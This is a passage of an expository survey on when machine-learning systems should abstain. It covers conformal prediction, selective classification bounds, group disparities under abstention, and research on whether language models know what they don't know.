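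They also trained a linear classifier on labelled representations of familiar and unfamiliar images to estimate how much information networks lose. Even for the largest DINOv2 network, the classifier's AUC was more than 0.05 short of perfect. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is too strong because a more flexible classifier might recover more of the information. Linear probes for disc colour failed in the Othello network even though the network contained that information.

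*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a study by an independent researcher, supports the view that the information needed to distinguish unfamiliar inputs often survives. In 19 settings, a classifier given labelled examples of the unfamiliar inputs separated them with an AUC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such labels did as well. In an early test on scanned documents, a detector had an AUC of 0.326, far worse than guessing, because the test counted memos as unfamiliar although the network had trained on them. When the network was retrained without memos, the AUC was 0.911. Some apparent failures of detection may therefore be faults in the test.

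The evidence supports Li and colleagues' criticism most strongly for new categories that resemble the old ones. The criticism is weaker when a system is given the wrong kind of image, a cruder mistake that a broadly trained network can usually detect.

### Why no score would flag the asthma patients

The pneumonia records of Caruana and colleagues present a harder problem because they contained many patients with asthma. A new asthmatic patient would therefore lie close to the others in any reasonable representation and have an ordinary likelihood. Networks trained on the same records would also tend to give similar, low estimates of the risk. None of these methods would detect the gap, although this is an inference from how they work, not an experimental result.

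Two asthmatics could have identical entries for all 46 features, even though one is bound for intensive care and the other is about to be sent home. The record is itself a representation, and it merges the two cases before any program sees the data. Because nobody recorded the difference between them, even an invertible network can't recover it.

The estimate was also correct for the patients in the records. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describes the same kind of pneumonia model as good for health insurers, who want to forecast deaths under the usual care. A doctor wants to know what would happen without that care. The model is wrong only when it is used to answer the doctor's question, and a patient's entries don't show how it is being used.

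Anyone can see the problem in the readable model of Caruana and colleagues, because asthma has its own graph, which shows a lower risk. An expert can delete the graph, so that asthma has no effect on the prediction, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The expert must choose the size of the increase, because it can't be estimated from the records. The graphs also have error bars, calculated by refitting the model to 100 resampled versions of the records. Wide bars can be a sign of scarce data, but a false pattern that appears in every version gets a narrow bar.

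### Blank entries and missing entries

A model that people supply makes a missing fact easier to notice because it lists the facts it needs. If nobody has measured a patient's urea, a doctor filling in CURB-65 sees a blank. But this advantage depends on how people record missing values. The pneumonia data used 0 for unmeasured urea levels and heart rates, so the missing values looked like measurements. The learned model then treated a urea of 0 as a sign of lower risk, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy.

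If a model has no entry for a concept, it cannot detect that gap, whether people supplied the model or a machine learned it. Two 70-year-olds with the same signs get the same CURB-65 score even if one has cancer, and the score groups together far more patients than a typical neural network would. People can read the score's five features, but they still have to think of cancer themselves to notice that it is missing.

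### Searching from outside

People can test a model whose inner workings they can't read. A doctor could enter the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and see whether the predicted risk changes in the expected direction. This test would also have exposed the asthma pattern in the neural networks of the 1990s, if someone had thought to try it.

A hospital could pay people to find cases in which the system is confident and wrong. Staff spend their time on cases that the system marks as doubtful, so confident errors can go unchecked for years. Random checks are slow, because if one confident answer in 500 is wrong, a reviewer has to examine about 500 to find one error. A nurse who suspects that the system misjudges pregnant women can go straight to those cases. The hospital should pay more for a new kind of error than for another example of a known one, or it may receive the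 same mistake many times.

Such a search works only if someone can determine the right answer independently. The hospital's records can't provide that answer for an asthmatic whom the aid would send home, so it has to come from medical knowledge outside the data.

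## When should a system decline to answer, and what can be guaranteed?

An uncertainty score is useful only if somebody decides how much uncertainty is too much. In the simplest case, this depends on how bad a wrong answer would be compared with no answer.

### Chow's rule

Suppose an error costs 10 and abstaining costs 1, perhaps because a specialist then has to look at the case. If the system's best answer has a probability p of being right, giving it costs 10 × (1 − p) on average. Answering is therefore no more expensive than abstaining when

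10 × (1 − p) ≤ 1, which means p ≥ 0.9.

In general, a system should decline to answer when its probability of being correct is below 1 − (penalty for abstaining) / (penalty for an error). C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters, developed this rule in papers published in 1957 and 1970.

If an error costs 1 and abstaining costs 0.2, a system facing a yes-or-no question should answer "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answer "no" when it is below 0.2, and otherwise abstain. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system doesn't need the exact probability, because 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows the cost of abstaining to vary from case to case. A hospital might accept a lower threshold for answering at night, when no specialist is on duty.

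The rule treats all errors as equally bad, but on the pneumonia ward some are worse than others. In the earlier example, sending home a patient who then dies had a loss of 20, and admitting one who would have survived at home had a loss of 1. Suppose that consulting a specialist has a loss of 0.5 and that the specialist is always right. For a patient with a risk of death r, the average loss is 20r if she is sent home and 1 − r if she is admitted. The policy with the lowest average loss is to send patients home below a risk of 2.5%, admit them above 50%, and consult the specialist about everyone in between. The program should therefore refer a patient with a 10% risk to the specialist, even though it gives her a 90% chance of survival.

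Chow assumed that the probabilities were known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that his rule does poorly when the estimates are far off, and that other researchers proposed separate thresholds for different classes to compensate. If a network assigns 95% confidence to answers that are right only 85% of the time, those answers pass the 0.9 threshold. With a penalty of 10 for an error and 1 for abstaining, they incur an average penalty of 1.5, which is worse than abstaining.

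### Risk and coverage

Often nobody can quantify the harm an error would do. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that hands control back to a human driver. It suggests choosing an acceptable error rate instead and letting the system abstain as often as needed to meet it. Researchers call this selective prediction.

Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a system answers all 100 cases it is given and gets 20 wrong, which is a risk of 20% at 100% coverage. If it answers only the 60 cases in which it is most confident and gets 3 wrong, its risk is 5% at 60% coverage. It would have got 17 of the 40 declined cases wrong and 23 right. Repeating the calculation for every confidence threshold gives a risk-coverage curve, from which a hospital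 can choose the combination it prefers.

The curve depends only on how confidence ranks the cases. A network whose confidence is always too high can still have an excellent curve, but it would answer too often under Chow's rule.

### A bound from held-out cases

Three errors in 60 answers could be luck. To allow for this, Geifman and El-Yaniv use held-out cases. If the system answers m of them and makes k errors, they find the risk b that solves

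Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(m, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(m−j) = δ,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from m. The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer if the true risk were b. With a small δ, a true risk above b would make such a good result very unlikely. For 3 errors in 60 answers and δ = 0.05, b is about 12.4%. For 30 errors in 600 answers, the observed risk is the same but b falls to about 6.7%.

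This calculation holds only if people fix the threshold before looking at the results. If they try many thresholds and keep the best, they will tend to pick one that did well by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm limits the number of attempts. It sorts the held-out cases by confidence and repeatedly halves the range in which the best threshold could lie, so 5,000 cases need only 13 attempts. It also divides δ by the number of attempts, which keeps the chance that any of the 13 bounds is wrong below δ.

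They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a network that got about 6.5% of the photographs wrong when it answered every time. They set δ to 0.001, used about 5,000 photographs to choose the threshold and tested the result on another 5,000:

| Highest acceptable risk | Share of photographs answered | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% |

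The bound does not guarantee how often the system will answer, which depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On ImageNet at 60% coverage, ranking photographs by the network's highest probability gave an error rate of 10%, while ranking them by dropout sampling gave more than 20%. With a poor ranking, a system may have to decline nearly everything to meet the target, or no threshold may meet it.

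### Training a network to decline

In that method, the network learns to answer every case and people add a threshold later. Geifman and El-Yaniv's next design, *SelectiveNet* (2019), learns to answer and to decline together. A shared network computes a representation, and three small output networks, called heads, use it. The prediction head gives the answer f(x), and the selection head gives a number g(x) between 0 and 1. The system answers only if g(x) is above 0.5. The third, auxiliary head makes predictions only during training.

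The training loss has the form

L = α · [Σ gᵢ·ℓᵢ / Σ gᵢ + penalty for low coverage] + (1 − α) · L_h,

where ℓᵢ is the prediction head's loss on case i, L_h is the auxiliary head's loss on all cases, and α sets the balance between the two. The fraction lets the network reduce its loss by giving difficult cases a low g. Without the penalty, it could do this by rejecting almost everything, so the designers choose a target coverage and penalize the network for falling below it.

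The auxiliary head forces the shared layers to learn from every case. Without it, a network with a 70% coverage target could neglect the hardest 30% of cases from the start, before it had learned basic features such as edges. According to *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks* (2023), the designers found that the network would then overfit the cases it had selected. Even with the auxiliary head, a coverage target in the training loss is no guarantee for new patients, so a hospital would still need held-out cases to bound the risk.

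### Answering with a set

A system that can't choose between two diagnoses can report both. Conformal prediction turns the output of any trained model into a set of possible answers that contains the truth with a chosen probability. In this method, "coverage" means the share of sets that contain the truth, not the share of cases the system answers.

The common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for a network that diagnoses pneumonia:

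1. Set aside n cases with known diagnoses that the network did not train on. These are the calibration cases.
2. Choose a score that is high when an answer fits the input badly, such as 1 minus the probability that the network gives to that answer.
3. Calculate the score of the correct diagnosis for each calibration case, and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Choose an error allowance α and take as the threshold q the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. With 99 cases and an allowance of 10%, this is 100 × 0.9, so q is the 90th smallest score.
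5. For a new patient, report every diagnosis whose score is at most q.

Suppose q is 0.85 and the network gives a new patient probabilities of 0.70 for bacterial, 0.25 for viral and 0.05 for fungal pneumonia. The scores are 0.30, 0.75 and 0.95, so the set contains bacterial and viral pneumonia, whose scores are below q. If the answer is a number, such as days in hospital, the score can be the absolute error of the prediction. The result is a range that extends q on either side of the prediction.

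The proof assumes only that the 99 calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally probable. This holds if the cases are independent draws from one population. The new patient's correct diagnosis also has a score, which is still unknown. If there are no ties, exchangeability makes that score equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th among the 100 scores. The score is at most q exactly when it is among the 90 smallest, so the set contains the correct diagnosis with a probability of 90%, and ties can only raise this probability.

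The proof does not require the network to be good. A poor network gives low probabilities to many correct diagnoses, which raises q and makes the sets larger. With fewer than nine calibration cases and an allowance of 10%, the required position is past the end of the list. As *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, the threshold is then infinite and every set contains every possible answer.

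### What the 90% refers to

*Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) points out that the probability is averaged over possible calibration sets as well as possible new cases. A hospital calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for many patients, so an unlucky calibration set affects all of them. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) derives how much long-run coverage varies between calibration sets. With 99 calibration cases each, about nine hospitals in ten would have long-run coverage between 85% and 94%. With 999, that range narrows to between 88% and 92%.

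The 90% applies to all sets together, so a system that answers when its set contains one diagnosis, and calls a doctor otherwise, can be wrong in more than 10% of its answers. Suppose 60 of 100 sets contain one diagnosis and 10 of those are wrong, while the other 40 contain two diagnoses and always include the right one. Coverage is 90%, yet the system is wrong in 10 of the 60 cases it handles alone, or about 17%. A hospital that wants to limit errors among the answers given needs a bound on that rate, such as the one from Geifman and El-Yaniv.

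The same averaging can hide poor coverage in a group of patients. If 900 of 1,000 patients have no cancer and the sets cover 94% of them, the sets can cover 54% of the 100 patients with cancer and still reach 90% overall. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) makes this point in its subtitle with the words "marginal validity is not enough for subgroup reliability".

A doctor treating Mrs Smith would prefer a 90% guarantee for patients exactly like her. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain that nobody can give one without assumptions about how the data are distributed. According to *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025), if the features are continuous, any method that achieves such coverage for every possible distribution must produce trivial sets. This is because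 no calibration patient has exactly the same blood values as Mrs Smith if the measurements are precise enough. Outcomes at her exact values could differ greatly from those at nearby values, and the data would look the same. A method that must work for every distribution has to allow for this. One way is to list every possible answer for a random 90% of patients and no answer for the rest. This covers 90% of every kind of patient but gives the doctor no useful information.

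A weaker demand is 90% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the patients. The hospital can meet it by cutting the allowed overall error rate from 10% to 1%, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would be at most 10% of it. But the sets may then be too large to be useful, and results by Barber and colleagues suggest that even relaxed targets like this are inherently difficult to meet.

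Groups that somebody has named in advance are much easier to protect. If a hospital has 99 calibration patients with cancer, it can calculate a separate threshold from them, and the proof then applies within that group. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) generalizes this idea by showing that the ordinary method amounts to fitting a single constant to the scores, and replacing that constant with a formula that can use a patient's features. The guarantee then extends to the groups that people include in the formula. As with CURB-65, cancer patients get no protection as a group if nobody thought to include cancer.

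### When the data change

If the hospital replaces its X-ray scanner, old and new patients are no longer exchangeable, and the proof fails at its first step. A weaker guarantee may still hold. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) proves coverage of at least 1 − α − η for some kinds of non-exchangeable data, where η is an extra allowance for error. With α at 10% and η at 3%, for example, the guarantee falls from 90% to 87%.

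*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives the calibration cases different weights when calculating the threshold. A hospital might give more weight to recent patients, who are more likely to resemble the next one. This helps with gradual change, but it can't make up for calibration data with no images from the new scanner.

Conformal prediction wouldn't reveal the asthma problem either, because its prediction sets can have the guaranteed coverage for asthmatics as long as the hospital keeps treating them in intensive care. The guarantee would no longer hold once the hospital used the model to change that care.

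### Why real systems fall short of the ideal

An ideal selective system would rank every right answer above every wrong one. If it gets 80 of 100 cases right, it could answer those 80 without an error. At 90% coverage it would have to include ten errors, so its accuracy would be 80/90, or 89%. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far real systems fall below this ideal. They call the difference in accuracy at each coverage the selective classification gap, and they bound it by a sum of five terms:

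- chance in the outcome, which no model could predict;
- limits of the model, which may be too simple for the task;
- poor ranking of right and wrong answers;
- the small number of test cases;
- practical faults, such as incomplete training or a change in the data.

The first term means that no system could close the whole gap. Suppose that 10 of 100 patients will die and nothing in their records distinguishes them from the rest. A program that predicts survival for all 100 is 90% accurate. The ideal ranking would put those ten patients last, but no real program could identify them from the records.

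People can easily choose the wrong remedy for poor ranking. Temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's scores by one number, hardly changes the order of the cases. It can't change the order when there are two classes, though it sometimes can with three. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, a network's highest probability is 57.6% for one input and 51.2% for another. Dividing the scores by 3 changes these probabilities to 41.1% and 42.8%, so the second input now ranks first. But such swaps need unusual combinations of scores. In tests on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged, while ensembles of five networks reduced the gap most. Better calibration still helps a hospital that uses Chow's rule with a fixed threshold of 0.9, because the rule depends on the probabilities themselves.

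They also suggest checking whether a ranking could be better by training a second, small network to predict the first network's errors from its representation. If the second network predicts errors more accurately than the first network's confidence does, the representation contains information about errors that the confidence score doesn't use. On CIFAR-10, the second network improved little on the first network's confidence. On CIFAR-100 and a collection of car photographs, it did considerably better than the confidence of single networks, with or without temperature scaling, but only slightly better than an ensemble.

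In a smaller experiment with multiple-choice questions, Rabanser and Papernot compared two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 language model. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the 4-billion-parameter model answered 59.6% correctly and had an average gap of 10.7 points over all levels of coverage. The 12-billion-parameter model answered 74.5% correctly and had an average gap of 8.2 points. The smaller model's gap was 1.8 points on the easiest quarter of the questions and 31.6 points on the "noisiest" quarter. Rabanser and Papernot attribute this difference to chance in the answers. However, they sorted the questions by how much people and language models agreed on them, so the noisiest quarter may also include hard questions that have a clear answer.

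They acknowledge that the five terms affect one another, so it is difficult to say how much each contributes. A larger model, for example, may both answer and rank better. The gap also widened as test images became less like the training images, including on cancer images from a different hospital, so abstention became less effective as errors became more likely.

### Abstaining on scientific claims

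*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) applied selective prediction to scientific questions. One of six language models splits a claim into conditions that must hold for it to be true. A separate network scores how strongly each sentence of the evidence supports or contradicts each condition. The system's confidence is the largest difference between support and contradiction for any essential condition, and the system abstains if its confidence is too low.

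They conclude that abstention sharply reduces errors and matters more than the choice of language model. Their figures for PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions answered yes, no or maybe, don't support this at the coverage levels they list. The best model there, Flan-T5, got 44% of all questions wrong. At 80% coverage, when the system declined the fifth of the questions with the lowest confidence, 46.3% of its remaining answers were wrong. The error rate rose for all six models, by between 0.6 and 4.5 points. The choice of model made a much larger difference, with error rates at 80% coverage ranging from 46.3% to 66.3%.

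On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, abstaining on a fifth of the cases did lower the error rate, from about 60% to about 50%. But when Abdaljalil and colleagues switched off the evidence check, the system gave every claim the same default answer and scored 100%. The claims apparently all had the same correct answer, so the test can't show whether the full system distinguishes supported claims from unsupported ones. The PubMedQA result shows that abstaining on low confidence can make a system worse when its confidence doesn't reliably predict its errors.

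### Unequal effects on groups

Even when abstention improves average accuracy, some groups may not benefit. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested abstention on five collections of photographs, X-rays and text in which networks are known to learn misleading patterns. One task was to detect fluid around the lung in 156,848 chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube. It then tends to miss the fluid in patients without a tube, who may still be undiagnosed and untreated.

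Average accuracy improved on all five collections as the networks abstained more. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, halving coverage raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the group with the worst results and from 77% to 95% for the group with the second-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, a test of recognising hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy for the worst group fell as the network abstained more, because the network was more likely to be wrong about that group when it was more confident.

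Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the network's confidence if its answer is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. Abstention removes the cases with margins near zero. Suppose the margins in each of two groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the system abstains whenever its confidence is below 1:

| Centre of the group's margins | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy with abstention |
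|---|---|---|
| +1 | 84% | 96% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 18% |

In the second group, wrong answers are more likely than right ones to be confident, so abstention removes about 78% of the right answers but only 55% of the wrong ones. For symmetric curves of this kind, Jones and colleagues prove that more abstention always raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below. Real margins are often asymmetric, and on three of the five collections the worst group's accuracy rose at some levels of coverage and fell at others.

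They also compared each network with an imaginary system that gives as many right answers and as many wrong answers as the network, but abstains without regard to group. The networks did substantially worse than this system on the worst-off groups. Results were similar when they used dropout sampling to measure confidence.

Their remedy is to make the network more equal before it abstains at all. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all cases. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

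L = max over groups g of (average loss in group g).

Accuracy differed much less between groups in networks trained this way, and abstention then improved the worst group's accuracy too. On the X-rays and on bird photographs, the worst group still gained slightly less than it would have if abstentions had been spread evenly.

Equal accuracy doesn't determine who goes without an answer. Rabanser and Papernot warn that a system may abstain more often for some groups, and that an institution could use claimed uncertainty as an excuse to turn away people it doesn't want to serve. They recommend reporting the gap separately for sensitive groups and documenting what happens to the cases the system declines.

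Group DRO also requires a group label for each training case. For the X-rays, the label recorded whether the patient had a tube or another support device. The intensive-care data that Gennatas and colleagues used had no entry for breathing tubes, so group DRO could not have protected the patients who had one.

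## Do language models know what they do not know?

To abstain usefully, a model must rank its right answers above its wrong ones. This is harder for a language model than for an X-ray classifier, because a language model can word the same answer in many ways and its output doesn't include a probability that the answer is true.

The question in the heading combines three others: whether a model's activations contain a signal that it lacks an answer, whether people can read any such signal, and whether the signal affects whether the model answers. A model can still answer a question when its activations clearly indicate that the question has no answer.

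### The probabilities of the words

A language model's token probabilities depend on wording as well as content. Suppose a doctor asks which antibiotic to try first, and the model always names amoxicillin. It might start its answer with "Amoxicillin" 40% of the time, "The" 35% of the time and "Doctors" 25% of the time. The probability is split among these words because the model can word the same recommendation in several ways. This problem disappears if the answer has to be a single letter, as in a multiple-choice question.

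Jiang, Araki and colleagues found in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) that three language models of the time, including GPT-2, were poorly calibrated on question answering. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues got better results in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) with Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. When the models chose between lettered options, the largest ones were well calibrated even on difficult questions, and calibration improved with size.

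The question format greatly affected the results. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply, calibration got worse, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. Comparing listed answers is evidently easier than judging whether any of them is right. A doctor often has to judge whether any of the listed diagnoses is right, because the true one may not be on the list.

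### What later training does to calibration

Those models had only learned to predict the next token. Developers usually train a chatbot further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts the model towards answers that people rate highly.

A simplified case shows why this can distort the probabilities. Suppose answer A is right for 70% of questions of some type and answer B for the other 30%, and the model gives A a probability of q. The next-token loss is then, on average,

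−0.7 · log q − 0.3 · log(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.7, the true frequency. If the model instead earns a reward of 1 for each right answer, its average reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q). This keeps rising until q = 1, so training pushes the model to choose A every time.

Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested an RLHF model, which looked badly miscalibrated. Temperature scaling with T = 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. They warned that more intensive training might cause distortions that a single temperature can't correct.

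In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) needed a temperature of 4.1 to calibrate GPT-4o's probabilities on factual questions with four options. This reduced the expected calibration error to 4.6 percentage points. The AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.90, so the raw probabilities were far too high but ranked the answers well. The study did not test a version of GPT-4o from before post-training, so it can't show how much of the overconfidence post-training caused.

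### Asking the model

Kadavath and colleagues also asked a model to judge its own answers. The model answers a question, is then shown the question and its answer, and labels the answer "True" or "False". The probability it gives to "True" is called P(True). Without worked examples, P(True) stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated. With 20 examples it became reasonably calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were far more likely to be right than answers in general. Showing the model five of its sampled answers to the same question also helped, especially when the answers were short.

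Models of every size judged smaller models' answers more accurately than their own. This makes sense because a model's errors tend to be statements to which it already gives a high probability.

A second measure, P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", needs no proposed answer. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and trained the model to predict, from the question alone, how often it would be right. The table shows the largest model's AUC after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks listed.

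| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The ability to predict errors on trivia transferred well to arithmetic but only weakly to three other tasks. On new tasks, the estimates were often poorly calibrated, and most were too low. P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, may also partly measure how hard a question is for any model. When Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability but different training data, each was only somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

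People can also ask a model to rate its confidence in words. Kumaran and colleagues had models choose one of ten levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the token probabilities did.

### Agreement between samples

If a model has no firm basis for an answer, it may give a different one each time. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, measures this variation while ignoring differences in wording. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) divides the procedure into three steps:

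1. Ask the model the same question several times, sampling its answers at random.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if a second model judges that each implies the other.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ p_k · log₂ p_k, where p_k is the share of answers in group k.

The implication has to hold in both directions. "Amoxicillin" implies "an antibiotic", but "an antibiotic" doesn't imply "amoxicillin", so these are different answers.

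Suppose the model gives ten answers to the doctor's question, of which six recommend amoxicillin, three doxycycline and one azithromycin. The entropy is 0.44 + 0.52 + 0.33, or about 1.3 bits. If all ten answers recommend amoxicillin in different words, they form one group and the entropy is 0.

The calculation has several versions. *HalluScan* (2026) counts the answers in each group and divides the entropy by its highest possible value, which gives 0.39 in the first example. *OpenHalDet* (2026) weights each answer by its probability under the model.

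Much depends on how the answers are grouped. According to *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), the 2024 method compares each new answer with one representative of each existing group, so the order of the answers can affect the result. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) avoids this by linking every pair of answers that imply each other and treating each connected chain as a group. But one mistaken link can then put two different diagnoses in the same group.

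Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, let an answer belong partly to several groups. They build a table of similarities from these groups and calculate

U = −log Σ λᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the table's eigenvalues, which measure how much of the variation lies along each direction of meaning. Squaring them gives the dominant meanings more influence than in ordinary entropy.

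They tested the method on four models of 1 to 12 billion parameters and four sets of questions, one of them biomedical. Its average AUC was 0.8 to 2.6 points higher than that of semantic entropy, which was about 0.80. However, a simpler score that only adds up how similar the answers are came within 0.4 to 0.6 points of the new method. For the three larger models, most of the gain therefore seems to come from measuring degrees of similarity instead of sorting answers into separate groups.

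The extra samples take a lot of computation. On the smallest model, Li and Du's average AUC rose from 0.73 with three samples to 0.81 with ten, but did not improve further with 50. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates semantic entropy with a Bayesian method that needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance. *Semantic Entropy Probes* trains a probe to predict the entropy from the model's activations, so the trained probe needs no repeated sampling.

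### Errors that the model repeats

Disagreement between samples can reveal a confabulation, an arbitrary answer that changes from one sample to the next, but not an error that the model makes every time. If many web pages give the same wrong dose for a drug, a model trained on them may repeat it in all ten samples. The semantic entropy will then be 0, as it would be if all ten samples gave the correct dose.

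Drawing more samples or grouping them better can't solve this problem. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) notes that semantic entropy depends only on the model's distribution of answers. If that distribution is the same for a true answer and a false one, the score is also the same, and only information from outside the model can tell the two answers apart.

The same work adapts the method to single claims. It sorts 25 sampled answers by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and calculates the entropy of the three shares. A claim that all 25 answers contradict scores 0, the same as one that they all support, so anyone using this score would also need to check whether the answers support or contradict the claim.

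### Features for familiar names

The activations may contain some of the information that sampling misses. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for it in Google's Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

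Across all four categories, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. The film title "12 Angry Men" activated a known-name feature, while the invented title "20 Angry Men" activated an unknown-name feature.

These features also affected what the model did. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-name feature to the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model refused almost every question about unknown names, and also a question about a famous player. Removing that feature's direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one case the model then invented facts about a player who doesn't exist. The added features were about twice as large as the normal activations, so adding them pushed the model far outside its usual range. The effects were weaker in the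 two larger models.

The features seem to work partly by controlling attention. Some attention heads (separate copies of the attention operation within a layer) move facts from the position of a name to the end of the question. These heads attend less to unknown names, and adding the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to known ones.

Yet the model's statements about its own knowledge did not reliably reflect this signal. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even when it had got every fact about that name wrong.

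In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question. Features for familiar people and topics suppress this group, which allows the model to answer. The model declined to say which sport an invented person played, but when the researchers activated the familiarity features, it named a sport, apparently at random.

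This mechanism can go wrong when the model recognises a name but has not learned the answer. When asked to name a paper by a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper by other people. The familiarity features were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually made the model decline to answer. A model could fail in the same way on a common drug if it had learned a lot about the drug but not the right dose for a patient with kidney failure.

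The account is incomplete. Activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model refuse a question about Michael Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be very strong. The account also rests on a small number of prompts.

Ferrando and colleagues found another feature, related to the answer itself, that is active on text about undisclosed information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. In an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, the feature's activation just before the answer predicted errors with an AUC of 0.73. This is evidence of a signal, but the signal is too weak for a doctor to rely on.

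### The commit-abstain circuit

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) examines why a model may answer a question even though its activations indicate that the question has no answer. The study tested ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from five families, including Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3. Some of the questions had no definite answer, and others came with a text that lacked the information needed to answer them.

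They measured each model's preference just before it produced its first token:

Δ = (highest score of a token that starts an answer) − (highest score of a token that starts a refusal, such as "Unsure").

If Δ is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. The sign of Δ matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. Δ also separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUC of 0.81, so the activations contained information about whether a question was answerable. Even so, the model leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

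Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts responsible by giving every attention head and every MLP (the ordinary network of hidden units in each layer) a gate between 0 and 1 that scaled its output. They trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then added pressure to open all the gates and, separately, pressure to close them. They counted a part as promoting an answer if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close, and as promoting abstention if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open.

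The circuit consists of the 2% to 12% of parts that met one of these conditions. The parts that promote answering are more concentrated in earlier layers. Those that promote abstention tend to be in later layers, and their effect is often too weak to reverse the decision to answer.

When Nguyen and colleagues amplified the abstention parts by up to three times, the models answered fewer of the unanswerable questions (19.7%, down from 29.6%) but also declined more of the answerable ones (41.5%, up from 32.0%). Even when these parts were amplified a thousandfold, the models answered some unanswerable questions.

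Removing the parts that promote answering mostly made models answer more, when it should have made them abstain more. The rate of switches from abstaining to answering was 31.7%, compared with 3.4% in the other direction, and the AUC fell by 0.17 on average. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these parts carry much of the distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions. The two groups of parts therefore don't simply push a model towards answering or abstaining.

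Nguyen and colleagues also put the circuit to practical use by training a small network to decide from the circuit's activity whether a question was answerable. The network was 81.4% accurate, compared with 69.2% for the sign of Δ. Most of the improvement came from fewer needless refusals. The network wrongly declined 12.7% of answerable questions, compared with 32.0% for the sign of Δ, while these averages imply that the share of unanswerable questions let through fell only from about 30% to about 25%.

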